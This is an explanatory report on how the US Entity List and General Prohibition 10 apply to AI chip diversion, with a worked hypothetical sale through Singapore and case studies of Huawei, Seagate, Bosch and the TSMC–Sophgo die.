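# The Entity List and General Prohibition 10 as tools against AI chip diversion

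## How the Entity List and General Prohibition 10 work

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, institutions, individuals and addresses that nobody may supply with specified goods, software or technology without a licence. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) forbids anyone to deal in an item if they know that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Both belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

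BIS has used both the Entity List and General Prohibition 10 against the diversion of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Diversion means delivering an item to a user or country other than the one the parties declared or the law allows. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. But many of those chips are made outside the United States, and a diverted chip may pass through companies in several countries without entering American territory. For any such sale, a lawyer must first establish whether American rules apply, and then whether anyone needed a licence.

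### What the regulations cover

Whether the EAR apply depends mainly on the item and seldom on the nationality of the person handling it. Part 734 of the regulations, which defines their scope, lists five classes of items that are "subject to the EAR." The first two are everything physically in the United States, including goods in transit between two other countries, and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. The other three are foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled US content, are made directly with certain US technology or software, or come from a plant that itself depends on such technology. A French company that resells an American-made processor from a warehouse in Dubai is therefore handling an item subject to the EAR.

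That status alone does not mean a licence is required. Under BIS's *Part 736*, which contains the ten general prohibitions, a person may proceed without one unless the regulations state a requirement. Whether a licence is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose, and whether the person is otherwise supporting a weapons programme or a military intelligence user, for example through financing or freight forwarding. A classification code identifies the item. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS created both codes in October 2022. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of controlled items, are classified as EAR99. They usually need no licence unless they are going to a prohibited user, use or country.

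Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers can all require a licence. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country, so one company in Kuala Lumpur can transfer a rack of servers to another without moving it. Disclosing technology can also count. An engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a foreign colleague has made a "deemed" export or re-export to the colleague's country.

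BIS treats an item that passes through other countries as an export or re-export to the country where it is due to end up, so a delivery to Malaysia that spends a few days in a Singapore warehouse still counts as a shipment to Malaysia. A separate rule, General Prohibition Eight, restricts routing through seventeen named countries, including Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos but not Singapore or Malaysia.

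### Foreign-made goods

The de minimis rule applies to foreign-made products that contain American parts or software. The exporter divides the value of the controlled US content, meaning content that would itself need a licence for the same destination, by the value of the finished product. The product comes under the EAR if this share exceeds 25 percent for most countries, or 10 percent for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, the countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism or embargoes unilaterally.

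Suppose a server worth 200,000 dollars contains controlled US parts worth 30,000 dollars. The US share is 15 percent, so the EAR apply if the server is going to Iran but not, on this test, if it is going to China. If the parts were worth 60,000 dollars, the share would be 30 percent and the EAR would apply in both cases. The exporter calculates the share and must keep a record of the method. BIS has abolished the threshold for some products, including foreign-made computers above a set performance level that contain certain US-origin chips and are going to any of a specified group of countries.

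The test counts only US-origin content. Much of an AI server's value lies in its chips, and chips made in Taiwan are themselves foreign-made goods. The foreign direct product rules therefore matter more for AI hardware.

A foreign direct product rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR because of how somebody made it. Each rule has a product test and a test of destination, end use or end user, and the item has to pass both. There are two ways to pass the product test:

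- The item is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, meaning its immediate result. A chip that engineers designed with American design software is the standard case.
- The item comes from a plant, or from a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology or software. A major component is equipment essential to production, testing equipment included. It makes no difference where the manufacturer built the machine.

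The plant test makes the rules broad because chip factories around the world use equipment that contains American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS adopted the rules on AI chips because many of the chips come from manufacturers outside the United States that rely on US software, technology or tools. BIS limits each rule to particular combinations of items, destinations, end users and end uses, so the rules don't cover everything these factories make.

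The advanced computing rule, for instance, covers chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090 and some related products. Other rules cover chipmaking equipment or parts for Chinese supercomputers. An item that passes both tests is subject to the EAR, and the exporter then works out separately whether the transaction needs a licence.

In several of these rules, the second test includes a knowledge requirement. The supercomputer rule, for example, applies only if there is knowledge that the item will go into, or help to make or maintain, a supercomputer in China or Macau. The same part from the same foreign supplier can therefore fall inside or outside American jurisdiction depending on what the supplier knows. To help with this uncertainty, BIS has drafted a model certificate in which a supplier can state that its product would fall under the rules for certain destinations or users. The certificate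 is optional, and BIS does not accept it as the whole of a buyer's checks. BIS can also notify a company individually that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR.

### The Entity List

The rules so far depend on goods and destinations. The Entity List adds licence requirements for particular recipients, on top of whatever else applies. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) restates the legal standard in section 744.11 of the EAR, which requires BIS to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The party need not have broken any law, and BIS does not need a court's approval before listing it.

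In December 2024, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 entities, most of them Chinese companies in the chip industry, for a range of reasons. BIS listed some for helping to make chips for military use, and others because they might pass US-origin goods to parties already on the list. It also listed two investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, for helping the Chinese government buy foreign companies with sensitive chipmaking skills.

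The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, makes Entity List decisions. Commerce chairs it, and its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or modify one. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed. As written, the unanimity rule also applies to changes that make an existing entry stricter.

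BIS publishes each addition as a final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The 2018 Act exempts these rules from the usual advance notice and public comment, so a company may learn of its listing on the day the rule takes effect. Goods already on their way can usually still be delivered for a short period. When BIS added 26 entities and three addresses on 8 October 2025, shipments then aboard a carrier could still go ahead if they arrived by 7 November.

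A listed party can write to the committee's chair to ask for removal or a change to its entry. BIS replies with a written decision, which is final within the agency.

Each entry lists a country, a name with any aliases and addresses, a licence requirement, a licence review policy, and a reference to the rule that created it. The licence requirement defines which items the entry covers. It often covers "all items subject to the EAR", which includes office laptops as well as AI chips, but it can be narrower. The review policy sets out how BIS will treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. "Case-by-case" review starts without that presumption. One entry can combine the two. For SwaySure Technology, a Chinese chip firm, BIS presumes denial for a specified set of advanced chipmaking tools and technology and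 reviews other applications case by case.

Some entries are addresses with no named party. Under section 744.16, which sets out how the list operates, BIS may list an address that several listed parties share, or one whose occupant it does not know. The licence requirement then applies to every company using that address. Two of the October 2025 additions are neighbouring rooms, 1605 and 1605A, in a commercial building in Hong Kong's Mong Kok district.

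The licence requirement applies when a listed party, or a company at a listed address, is a "party to the transaction". Section 748.5 of the EAR describes four such roles. The purchaser agrees to buy the goods. The intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, that helps get them delivered. The ultimate consignee receives them abroad, and the end user ultimately uses them. If a listed freight forwarder handles a delivery to an unlisted university, the exporter therefore needs a licence. Owning shares in the buyer or repairing the goods a year later does not by itself make a company a party to the transaction.

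The list has been easiest to avoid through ownership, because an entry covers the company it names but not that company's subsidiaries. BIS has often responded by listing affiliates one at a time. Nine of the December 2024 entries, for example, include the name of Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment. In September 2025, BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule to apply Entity List restrictions automatically to any company owned 50 percent or more by listed parties (BIS, 2025). It suspended the rule in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

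Licence exceptions let exporters skip the licence application in certain situations, but almost none are available for listed parties. Section 744.16 allows a narrow exception for the safety of civil aircraft in India and Pakistan, and BIS occasionally includes another in a particular listing.

Footnotes to an entry extend its licence requirement to more foreign-made goods, through foreign direct product rules that apply only to the parties with that footnote. Three of them concern the chip industry:

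| Mark on the entry | Foreign-made goods that it adds |
|---|---|
| Footnote 1 | Any product of listed US electronics, computer or telecommunications technology, or of a plant that depends on it |
| Footnote 4 | The same, with encryption technology and software added to the list |
| Footnote 5 | Specified chipmaking equipment, including equipment that contains a chip from such a plant |

Unlike the advanced computing rule, which covers only chips and computers under certain codes, footnotes 1 and 4 set no performance threshold, so a modest processor can come under the EAR because of who is buying it. They also apply when the footnoted company has none of the four transaction roles, if the seller has knowledge that the item will go into a part, component or piece of equipment that the company produced, purchased or ordered. Footnote 5 targets chip production. BIS gives it to parties that make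 or may come to make the most advanced chips, and nine of the 140 entries added in December 2024 received it.

### General Prohibition 10

GP10, section 736.2(b)(10) of the EAR, applies to a transaction because of a past or expected violation, whereas the Entity List applies because of who the parties are. A breach of GP10 has five elements: (1) the item is subject to the EAR; (2) it has been, or is going to be, exported, re-exported or transferred; (3) a violation connected with the item "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur"; (4) the person knows of that violation; and (5) the person takes one of sixteen actions listed in the section.

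The table takes the verbs from the rule. The examples are illustrations of their ordinary meaning, not BIS's own.

| Verb | A dealing in unlawfully exported AI chips |
|---|---|
| Sell, transfer | A reseller supplies a customer, or a company hands its servers to an affiliate |
| Export, re-export | A trader ships the chips out of the United States, or from one foreign country to another |
| Finance | A bank lends the purchase price |
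| Order, buy | A data centre sends a purchase order, or pays the invoice |
| Remove | A workshop takes the chips out of their servers |
| Conceal | A warehouse manager hides them from an inspector |
| Store | A logistics firm keeps them on its shelves |
| Use | A developer trains a model on them |
| Loan, dispose of | The owner lends the servers to a partner, or scraps them |
| Transport, forward | A haulier carries the crates, or a forwarder arranges the next leg |
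| Otherwise service, in whole or in part | A technician repairs one board |

GP10's list of prohibited acts covers almost everything a person can do with a chip, and it has no time limit. An owner who learns that a chip was part of an unlicensed shipment three years and four owners ago may not keep using it, sell it, or throw it away. Read literally, the rule even bars leaving it in a locked room, because that is storing it. No licence exception applies to GP10. The rule also forbids relying on a licence or an exception after notice that BIS has suspended or revoked it.

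All of this depends on knowledge, which section 772.1 of the EAR defines more broadly than the everyday meaning. It includes both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A buyer who notices that the paperwork names a different customer and decides not to ask can have knowledge in this sense without learning what happened. On that wording, the person must have been aware of something, so simple carelessness is not enough.

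BIS publishes lists of "red flags", circumstances suggesting that goods may be going somewhere they should not, and expects exporters to check for them and resolve any they find before proceeding. It can also argue that a whole class of goods probably involves an export violation, as its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) did for Chinese-designed AI chips.

The penalties are the same as for other export violations. As enacted in 2018, the Export Control Reform Act allows a civil fine per violation of up to 300,000 dollars, which BIS adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large chip order, twice the transaction value is the higher limit. BIS can also revoke licences and issue a denial order removing a company's export privileges, which binds everyone who deals with that company. For a wilful violation, the Act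 allows a criminal fine of up to one million dollars and, for an individual, up to twenty years in prison. Wilfulness is harder to prove than awareness of a high probability, so the same repair job could support a civil case under GP10 but not a criminal one.

A person who discovers a past violation can report it to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement under section 764.5(f) of the EAR and ask for permission to continue dealings that GP10 would otherwise forbid. BIS may agree after consulting its licensing and enforcement staff. The permission covers only future dealings. It does not excuse the original violation or replace any licence that the next shipment needs. A company that is unsure whether its plans need a licence can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

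### The named party and the item

The Entity List and GP10 fail in different ways. Anyone can search the list, and an exporter who finds a customer on it does not need to predict what that customer might do. A civil case over an unlicensed shipment to a listed party does not normally require BIS to prove knowledge, although General Prohibition Five, which brings the user-based controls into the general prohibitions, contains the word "knowingly". The list's weakness is that the license requirement depends on a name, an address or one of four roles, and a determined buyer can have a different name put on the order.

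Changing a company's name does not avoid GP10. If a chip has been exported without a required license, the prohibition applies to every later owner, carrier and repairer who knows about the violation, in any country and whether or not they are on the Entity List. The knowledge requirement is the weak point, because there is no public register of unlawfully exported chips and someone several sales down the line may not know a chip's history. GP10 also does not apply, however troubling the owner, if every earlier movement of the chip was lawful and nobody is planning an unlawful one.

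### An invented sale through Singapore

Suppose that in early December 2026 a distributor in Taiwan ships 1,000 Nvidia chips, worth $30 million, to a reseller in Singapore. Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips, and a factory in Taiwan made them. They are powerful enough to come under 3A090. The reseller, a Singaporean-owned firm, sells them to a company that runs a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre company is a wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese firm on the Entity List. The Chinese firm's entry covers all items subject to the EAR and has a footnote 4, but the subsidiary has no entry of its own. Nobody has applied for a licence. Before the end of the month, a third company, also Malaysian, takes on a contract to maintain the servers.

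1. **Are the chips subject to the EAR?** Yes, under the advanced computing rule. They are the direct product of American design technology, and the factory that made them uses equipment with American technology in it. The answer could change if the chips were too weak for 3A090. The advanced computing rule would then normally drop out, and the likeliest remaining route would be footnote 4, which needs the Chinese parent to be a party to the deal, or the chips to be going into equipment that the parent produced, purchased or ordered, with the seller's knowledge.

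2. **Does the distributor need a licence to ship from Taiwan to Singapore?** This is a re-export, and since 19 November 2026 the answer has been yes: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. If the distributor knows that the chips are going straight on to Malaysia, the law treats the shipment as a re-export to Malaysia, with the same result. An American buyer would change the answer. The rule exempts deliveries to an ultimate consignee or end user with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in the United States, on condition that the shipper reports them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An American-owned reseller that merely passed the chips on to this data centre would not meet that description.

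3. **Does the reseller need a licence to ship from Singapore to Malaysia?** It does, for two independent reasons. Malaysia is one of the five countries. And the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, which belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that advanced chips for such a company need a licence even when the company itself is somewhere else. Move the parent's headquarters to Turkey, where BIS has also listed companies, and the second reason disappears while the first remains.

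4. **Does the Entity List apply?** On these facts it does not. The subsidiary is the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and the end user, and it is not on the list. Its parent is only its owner. Several small changes would reverse this. The parent might sign the purchase order, or take delivery, or turn out to be the real user of the machines. The data centre might be at a listed address. Because of footnote 4, it would also be enough for the seller to know that the chips were going into servers that the parent had ordered. BIS would then apply the review policy in the parent's entry, in most cases a presumption of denial. And if the Affiliates Rule comes back after 10 January 2027, a sale on the same terms would come under the list through ownership alone.

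5. **May the data centre switch the servers on?** The distributor and the reseller have both made re-exports without the licences they needed, so there are violations in connection with the chips. GP10 now covers the data centre's buying and using them, provided it has knowledge. It knows who owns it, and it has never seen a licence, so it would find ignorance hard to plead. A convincing forged licence from the reseller might change that, at least until somebody noticed the forgery. On a 30-million-dollar sale the civil maximum, at twice the value, is 60 million dollars for each violation.

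6. **May the third company maintain them?** The Entity List has no bearing on this company, which has no role in the original transaction and is not sending a listed party anything. GP10 does apply, because "otherwise service" plainly describes its work. The question is what it knows. A technician who sees only a rack of working servers and a Malaysian customer probably knows nothing relevant. If the company has read that the customer belongs to a Chinese firm, knows that advanced chips for such customers need a licence, asks to see it and gets no answer, BIS could well argue that it was aware of a high probability. Had the distributor and the reseller obtained their licences and kept to the terms, there would be no violation for it to know about, and the repairs would be lawful despite the listed parent. Spare parts need a separate check in either case, since sending a replacement chip into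 Malaysia is a new re-export. So do the software keys that let a customer run the hardware or renew its licence, to which BIS applies the same level of control as to the hardware itself.

7. **What if the third company learns the truth halfway through the contract?** From that moment its position is the same as the data centre's in step 5, whatever it believed when it signed. It has to stop work, and it can report the violation and ask BIS for permission under section 764.5(f) to resume. Until BIS agrees, finishing a repair already under way would count as servicing the item, and so, on the wording of the rule, would mending a single board.

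## Huawei's listing and the reach over foreign-made goods

BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The listing cut Huawei off from most American goods, but foreign factories could still sell it parts that were not subject to the EAR. Over the next fifteen months, BIS extended its jurisdiction to many of those parts. In 2022, it adapted the rule it had written for Huawei to cover companies in supercomputing and AI chips.

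### The listing of May 2019

BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed Huawei mainly on the basis of a 13-count indictment brought by federal prosecutors in New York. The charges included supplying goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without the Treasury's permission. BIS required a licence for everything subject to the EAR, applied a presumption of denial to applications, and allowed no licence exceptions.

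BIS also listed 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 countries and territories, because it believed that Huawei would otherwise use them to get round the listing. One was HiSilicon, which designs Huawei's chips. BIS added another 46 affiliates in August 2019 and 38 more in August 2020, 22 of them cloud-computing businesses, according to its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Including Huawei itself, that made 153 companies, each of which BIS had to find and name.

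Some American goods still reached Huawei lawfully. A temporary general licence, which BIS issued in May 2019 and kept extending until August 2020, let suppliers keep existing networks running, support phones already in use and share security research. American carriers needed the licence too, because as many as a quarter of rural carriers used Huawei equipment, according to their trade association. When BIS let the licence expire, it kept only the part on security research, as a permanent exemption in a second footnote to Huawei's entries.

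### Parts from outside the United States

In 2019, a foreign supplier had to check its goods against the 25 percent de minimis threshold and the foreign direct product rule. The rule then covered only goods controlled for national security reasons and certain military and space items. An ordinary phone chip from Taiwan or South Korea could easily fall outside both tests. Its maker could then ship it to Huawei without a licence, while an American company selling a comparable chip needed one that BIS expected to refuse.

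BIS objected most to HiSilicon designing chips and paying outside manufacturers, which used American technology and software, to make them. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei* reports that BIS believed this undermined the purpose of the listing.

BIS therefore created footnote 1 on 15 May 2020, in an interim rule published in the Federal Register (2020), and attached it to Huawei's entries. The footnote made a foreign-made chip subject to the EAR if it came from a plant with essential equipment derived from listed US technology, it followed a design by Huawei or one of its listed affiliates, and the seller knew that it was going to one of them. BIS aimed the rule at HiSilicon's arrangement with its manufacturers. It did not cover standard parts, because Huawei had not designed them.

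Commenters pointed out that Huawei could still buy those standard parts. Others complained that many companies contribute to a modern chip, so that a manufacturer might not be able to tell whose design it was. On 17 August 2020 BIS answered both complaints by removing the design condition. It also replaced the requirement that the product be going to Huawei with a wider test. Since then the rule has had two parts:

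- **The product test.** The item is the direct product of US technology or software under any of sixteen classification codes for electronics, computers and telecommunications, or it comes from a plant that depends on such technology.
- **The party test.** The seller has knowledge that a footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into, or help to make or develop, something that such a company produced, purchased or ordered.

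An invented example shows the difference. A Taiwanese company makes a chip that controls the power supply in a phone, and sells the chip to Huawei. The chip is not on any control list, and American content accounts for 5 percent of its value. The factory that makes it uses etching machines derived from listed US technology.

| Date of sale | Chip of the manufacturer's own design | The same chip to a HiSilicon design |
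|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Not subject to the EAR, no licence | Not subject to the EAR, no licence |
| June 2020 | Not subject to the EAR, no licence | Subject to the EAR, licence required |
| October 2020 | Subject to the EAR, licence required | Subject to the EAR, licence required |

The June 2020 answer applies to chips whose production began after the rule took effect. For chips already in production, BIS allowed deliveries until 14 September, and it kept the same deadline for the August change. The manufacturer also could not avoid the August rule by selling to an unlisted assembly firm if it knew the firm was filling an order from Huawei.

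One association asked BIS to exempt analogue and radio chips made with processes that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. But it did relax its policy for items that could support only 4G or earlier telecommunications systems, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

Commenters also asked how a supplier should investigate its whole supply chain. BIS referred them to the EAR's definition of knowledge and its "know your customer" guidance. Any equipment under the listed codes would count as "essential" if it had a role in any stage of production, including inspection and testing.

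### Seagate's hard drives

Several large suppliers stopped selling to Huawei within a month. Micron, an American memory maker, halted shipments on 14 September 2020, and the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics stopped the next day. SK Hynix of South Korea applied for a licence. Only three companies could make hard disk drives, and two of them publicly ended sales to Huawei. The third, Seagate, an American company with factories in Asia and Northern Ireland, kept selling.

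BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC* covers 429 violations between 17 August 2020 and 29 September 2021, when Seagate supplied, or caused others to supply, about 7.4 million hard disk drives worth $1.1 billion to Huawei companies or in deals that involved them. Seagate had considered only the last stage of its manufacturing, but BIS considered the whole process, including a laser system that inspected disk surfaces for pits, bumps and particles. The system was the direct product of US technology under code 3E991, one of the sixteen codes covered by the rule on foreign-made goods. Because the system was used in production, it counted as essential, and any drive made in a plant that contained it needed a licence if it was going to Huawei. The machines that etched and coated parts of the drives' recording heads also triggered the licence requirement.

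The maker of those etching and coating machines wrote to Seagate in January 2021 to explain the restriction. Seagate kept shipping, and between January and September it approved over $1 billion in temporary credit lines so that Huawei could buy more. Export Compliance Daily reported that in October 2022 Seagate still maintained that its drives were not subject to the EAR.

Seagate settled on 19 April 2023 and admitted the conduct. It agreed to pay $300 million in instalments over five years and to undergo audits, and BIS suspended an order that would have denied the company its export privileges. *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) puts the fine at more than twice the estimated net profit on the sales. The fine was about 27 percent of the value of the sales, far below the legal maximum of twice that value.

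GP10 still applies to the drives for anyone who knows how Huawei got them.

### Bosch's sensors and software

Bosch, the German engineering group, made the same kind of mistake for longer and with much smaller sales. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes 109 violations between 16 September 2020 and 26 September 2024, worth $72.4 million. Of that, $70.4 million was for motion, pressure and other sensors from its subsidiary Bosch Sensortec, which are used in phones, wearable devices and cars. Another subsidiary, ETAS, sold Huawei $1.9 million of security software for cars. All of it was EAR99, meaning it was not listed on the Commerce Control List.

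BIS had jurisdiction over the eleven sensor models on two grounds. Nine contained tiny mechanical parts that Bosch made in Germany, using another non-American company's machines to deposit layers of silicon on wafers. Those machines were the direct product of listed US technology or software. The other two models contained a custom chip from a contract manufacturer outside the United States, whose equipment was also the direct product of such technology or software. Selling the finished sensors to Huawei therefore required a licence because of the equipment used to make their components.

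The software case goes further. ETAS tested each new release on microcontrollers that came from a non-American supplier but were the direct product of listed US technology or software. BIS treated the microcontrollers as a major component of the "plant" that produced the software, so testing on a few chips brought a German program under American law. Bosch settled, as Seagate had, so no court has ruled on whether the rule applies that broadly.

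Bosch's error began with an email on 25 August 2020, eight days after the rule changed. A compliance employee in Germany told Bosch Sensortec that its products were unaffected if they contained less than 25 percent American content. That is the de minimis test, which does not consider the equipment used to make a product. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of the period its American export control team had two people, one of whom spent only part of their time on the subject.

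The warnings started almost at once:

- In September 2020 a company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch Sensortec told it to assume that products handled on its equipment could not go to Huawei without a licence. Bosch replied that it was in compliance. The contractor wrote again to point out that the reply did not address the new rule, and nobody followed this up.
- The same month, Bosch's own American compliance staff asked which machines made the products it sold to Huawei. An executive at the subsidiary answered that the matter had been settled and that the team was too busy with the chip shortage.
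- In February 2021 the supplier of the silicon-layering machines asked for a certificate that their output would not go to companies with a footnote 1. A compliance employee correctly advised that this excluded Huawei, but the factory's staff relied on the August 2020 email and signed.
- In June 2023 a prospective supplier refused to let its chips go to Huawei and told Bosch Sensortec about Seagate's fine. A Bosch compliance employee put this down to the supplier's internal policy, and the managing director decided that the supplier was unsuitable.

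Bosch had set up an internal block on orders from Huawei, but its compliance staff in Germany kept releasing the orders. Other employees signed certificates for chip manufacturers without realising that Huawei had a footnote 1 designation on the Entity List.

On 17 June 2026 BIS announced a $36.2 million penalty against Bosch, which Holland & Knight (2026) note was half the value of the exports. Bosch had reported itself and cooperated. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, the first such decision by its National Security Division under a new corporate enforcement policy (Sithian, 2026, *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*). Bosch also agreed to give up about $3.6 million in profits, which BIS credited against the $36.2 million.

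### The delay before a penalty

Seagate's penalty came 32 months after its first unlawful shipment and almost 19 months after its last. Bosch's came five years and nine months after its first and nearly 21 months after its last. Part of that time passed before Bosch reported itself, so not all of it was spent on the investigation. Neither fine recovered the parts, which Huawei had by then used for years.

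BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, breached Entity List rules by sending machines through South Korea to a listed Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. The company paid a $252 million penalty, the legal maximum, in February 2026.

Micron, STMicroelectronics and the others stopped selling before BIS had penalised anybody under the new rule. They read it as covering them and either left the market or asked for a licence. Seagate and Bosch read it differently, and it did not stop them until somebody corrected their reading. Bosch went on selling for 17 months after Seagate's fine. A penalty on one company is a weak warning to another that believes the rule does not apply to it, although it may make the second company's suppliers more careful. Bosch's suppliers were careful, and repeatedly told it in letters and certificates that the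 rule did apply.

### Footnote 4 and Shanghai Fudan

BIS could easily apply the same method to other companies. In February 2022 BIS (2022) gathered its foreign direct product rules into one section and divided the Entity List rule into product scope and end-user scope. That October, when it introduced the controls on advanced chips, it widened the Entity List rule by adding footnote 4, which covers listed companies in supercomputing and advanced computing. In BIS's table of the rules, footnote 4 has nearly the same party test as footnote 1.

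On 12 September 2025 BIS listed Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese chip company, and several related businesses. According to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the group had acquired American goods in support of China's military modernisation and supplied chips directly to the military and security services. Shanghai Fudan had also supplied technology to military users in Russia. BIS imposed a licence requirement on all the companies for items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Of these companies, it applied footnote 4 only to Shanghai Fudan and Sino IC Technology, saying that they help to produce high-performance chips, including chips for AI.

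If the manufacturer of the Taiwanese power chip sells it to Shanghai Fudan after the listing, footnote 4 makes the chip subject to the EAR and the sale needs a licence. If it sells the chip to Shenzhen Fudan Microelectronics, which BIS listed on the same day without the footnote, the chip stays outside the EAR unless the manufacturer knows the chip will go into something that one of the two footnoted companies has made, bought or ordered. A listing's effect on a foreign supplier can therefore depend heavily on whether it includes footnote 4, which the later entry for Megaspeed lacks.

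### What the listing did to Huawei

The best direct evidence of lost supply comes from Seagate's internal correspondence. In January 2021 its staff warned that Huawei was "close to line down", meaning a production line might soon stop for lack of drives. Seagate had been Huawei's only drive supplier since 15 September. It had already moved drives intended for an American customer to China but still could not meet Huawei's demand.

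Yet Seagate's sales of drives to Huawei grew from under $400 million in 2019 to more than $600 million in 2020. Some of that growth must have come from orders its two competitors had given up, so it does not show that Huawei had more drives overall. The rule left Huawei short of drives but did not cut it off, because one of the three manufacturers had misread the rule. Bosch continued to supply sensors for three years after Seagate stopped supplying drives.

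Huawei also had time to prepare, because for the fifteen months before August 2020 it could lawfully stockpile as many standard foreign chips as suppliers outside the EAR would sell it. The softer review policy for 4G parts gave BIS room to license further sales, and any licence it granted reduced the loss caused by the listing. Some of Huawei's continued supply therefore resulted from BIS's licensing decisions rather than a failure of the rule.

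Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used a large commercial database of company accounts to compare changes in firms on the Entity List with changes in similar unlisted firms over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. They found that listing caused significant falls in revenue, employment and assets. This is good evidence that listing hurts the average target, but weaker evidence about Huawei, which had a special rule of its own and no similar company to serve as a comparison.

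By contrast, the findings on innovation are positive. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* applied the same method to manufacturers on China's stock markets and found that research spending, relative to firm size, rose by 16.58 percent in the year after a firm was added to the Entity List. Government subsidies and changes in firms' inventories were two of the reasons, and the inventory changes are consistent with stockpiling. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, using 2017 to 2022 data on companies traded on mainland exchanges, found increases in both patent applications and research spending, mainly among firms facing strong competition and high costs.

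A company that loses a foreign supplier may spend heavily just to reproduce a part it used to buy, and subsidies can encourage patents of little value, so more spending does not necessarily mean better technology. Other work on patent records has found that listing reduces the number and quality of a firm's patents, so the direction of the effect is not settled. Huawei is privately held, so it does not appear in samples of publicly traded companies.

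A listed firm can lose revenue and still spend more on research to replace foreign parts, especially if the state pays for some of it. Huawei had an advantage that most listed firms lack, because HiSilicon could already design advanced chips, but it needed a manufacturer to make them. Huawei later obtained chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo. In 2025, BIS issued a warning about Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

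## TSMC, Sophgo and the chips that reached Huawei

In October 2024, a chip made by TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, was found inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The chip matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not on the Entity List. BIS listed Sophgo three months later and changed the rules for companies that make advanced chips designed by others.

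### What a foundry knows about its customer

TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips to its customers' designs. The customer sends a design file, and the foundry prints the design many times on a silicon wafer, which is then cut into separate dies. The dies must then be packaged, which means mounting them on a base and connecting them to memory or to other dies. A foundry can do this itself, but a specialist packaging company often does it instead, and the foundry may never see the finished product.

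Two licence requirements could have stopped the supply of chips to Huawei, and both depended on what the foundry knew. The footnote 1 rule covers a foreign-made chip only if the seller has knowledge that Huawei is involved. The controls on advanced chips apply to any buyer in China, but to apply them, the foundry has to know that the chip is powerful enough to fall under 3A090. A customer that hides both the real buyer and the chip's performance can place an order that looks lawful.

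The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why a foundry might not find out that its dies are going into a product above the 3A090 limits. Its contract may forbid it from analysing the customer's design file, and even with the file it may struggle to work out the chip's performance. If another company does the packaging, that company can combine dies that look harmless into a product that exceeds the limits.

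BIS had tried to help foundries in October 2023 by adding a red flag for any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. It later concluded that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the limits, and that a customer could order a die just under that number. Also in October 2023, BIS put 13 Chinese companies involved in developing advanced chips on the Entity List, but Sophgo was not among them.

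### The die in the Ascend 910B

TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, analysed the package and die of Huawei's Ascend 910B processor in 2024 (TechInsights, 2025). The Indian magazine Businessworld reports that TechInsights identified a TSMC-made chip among the several in the processor, and that TSMC then notified the Taiwanese and American authorities and began investigating its supply chain.

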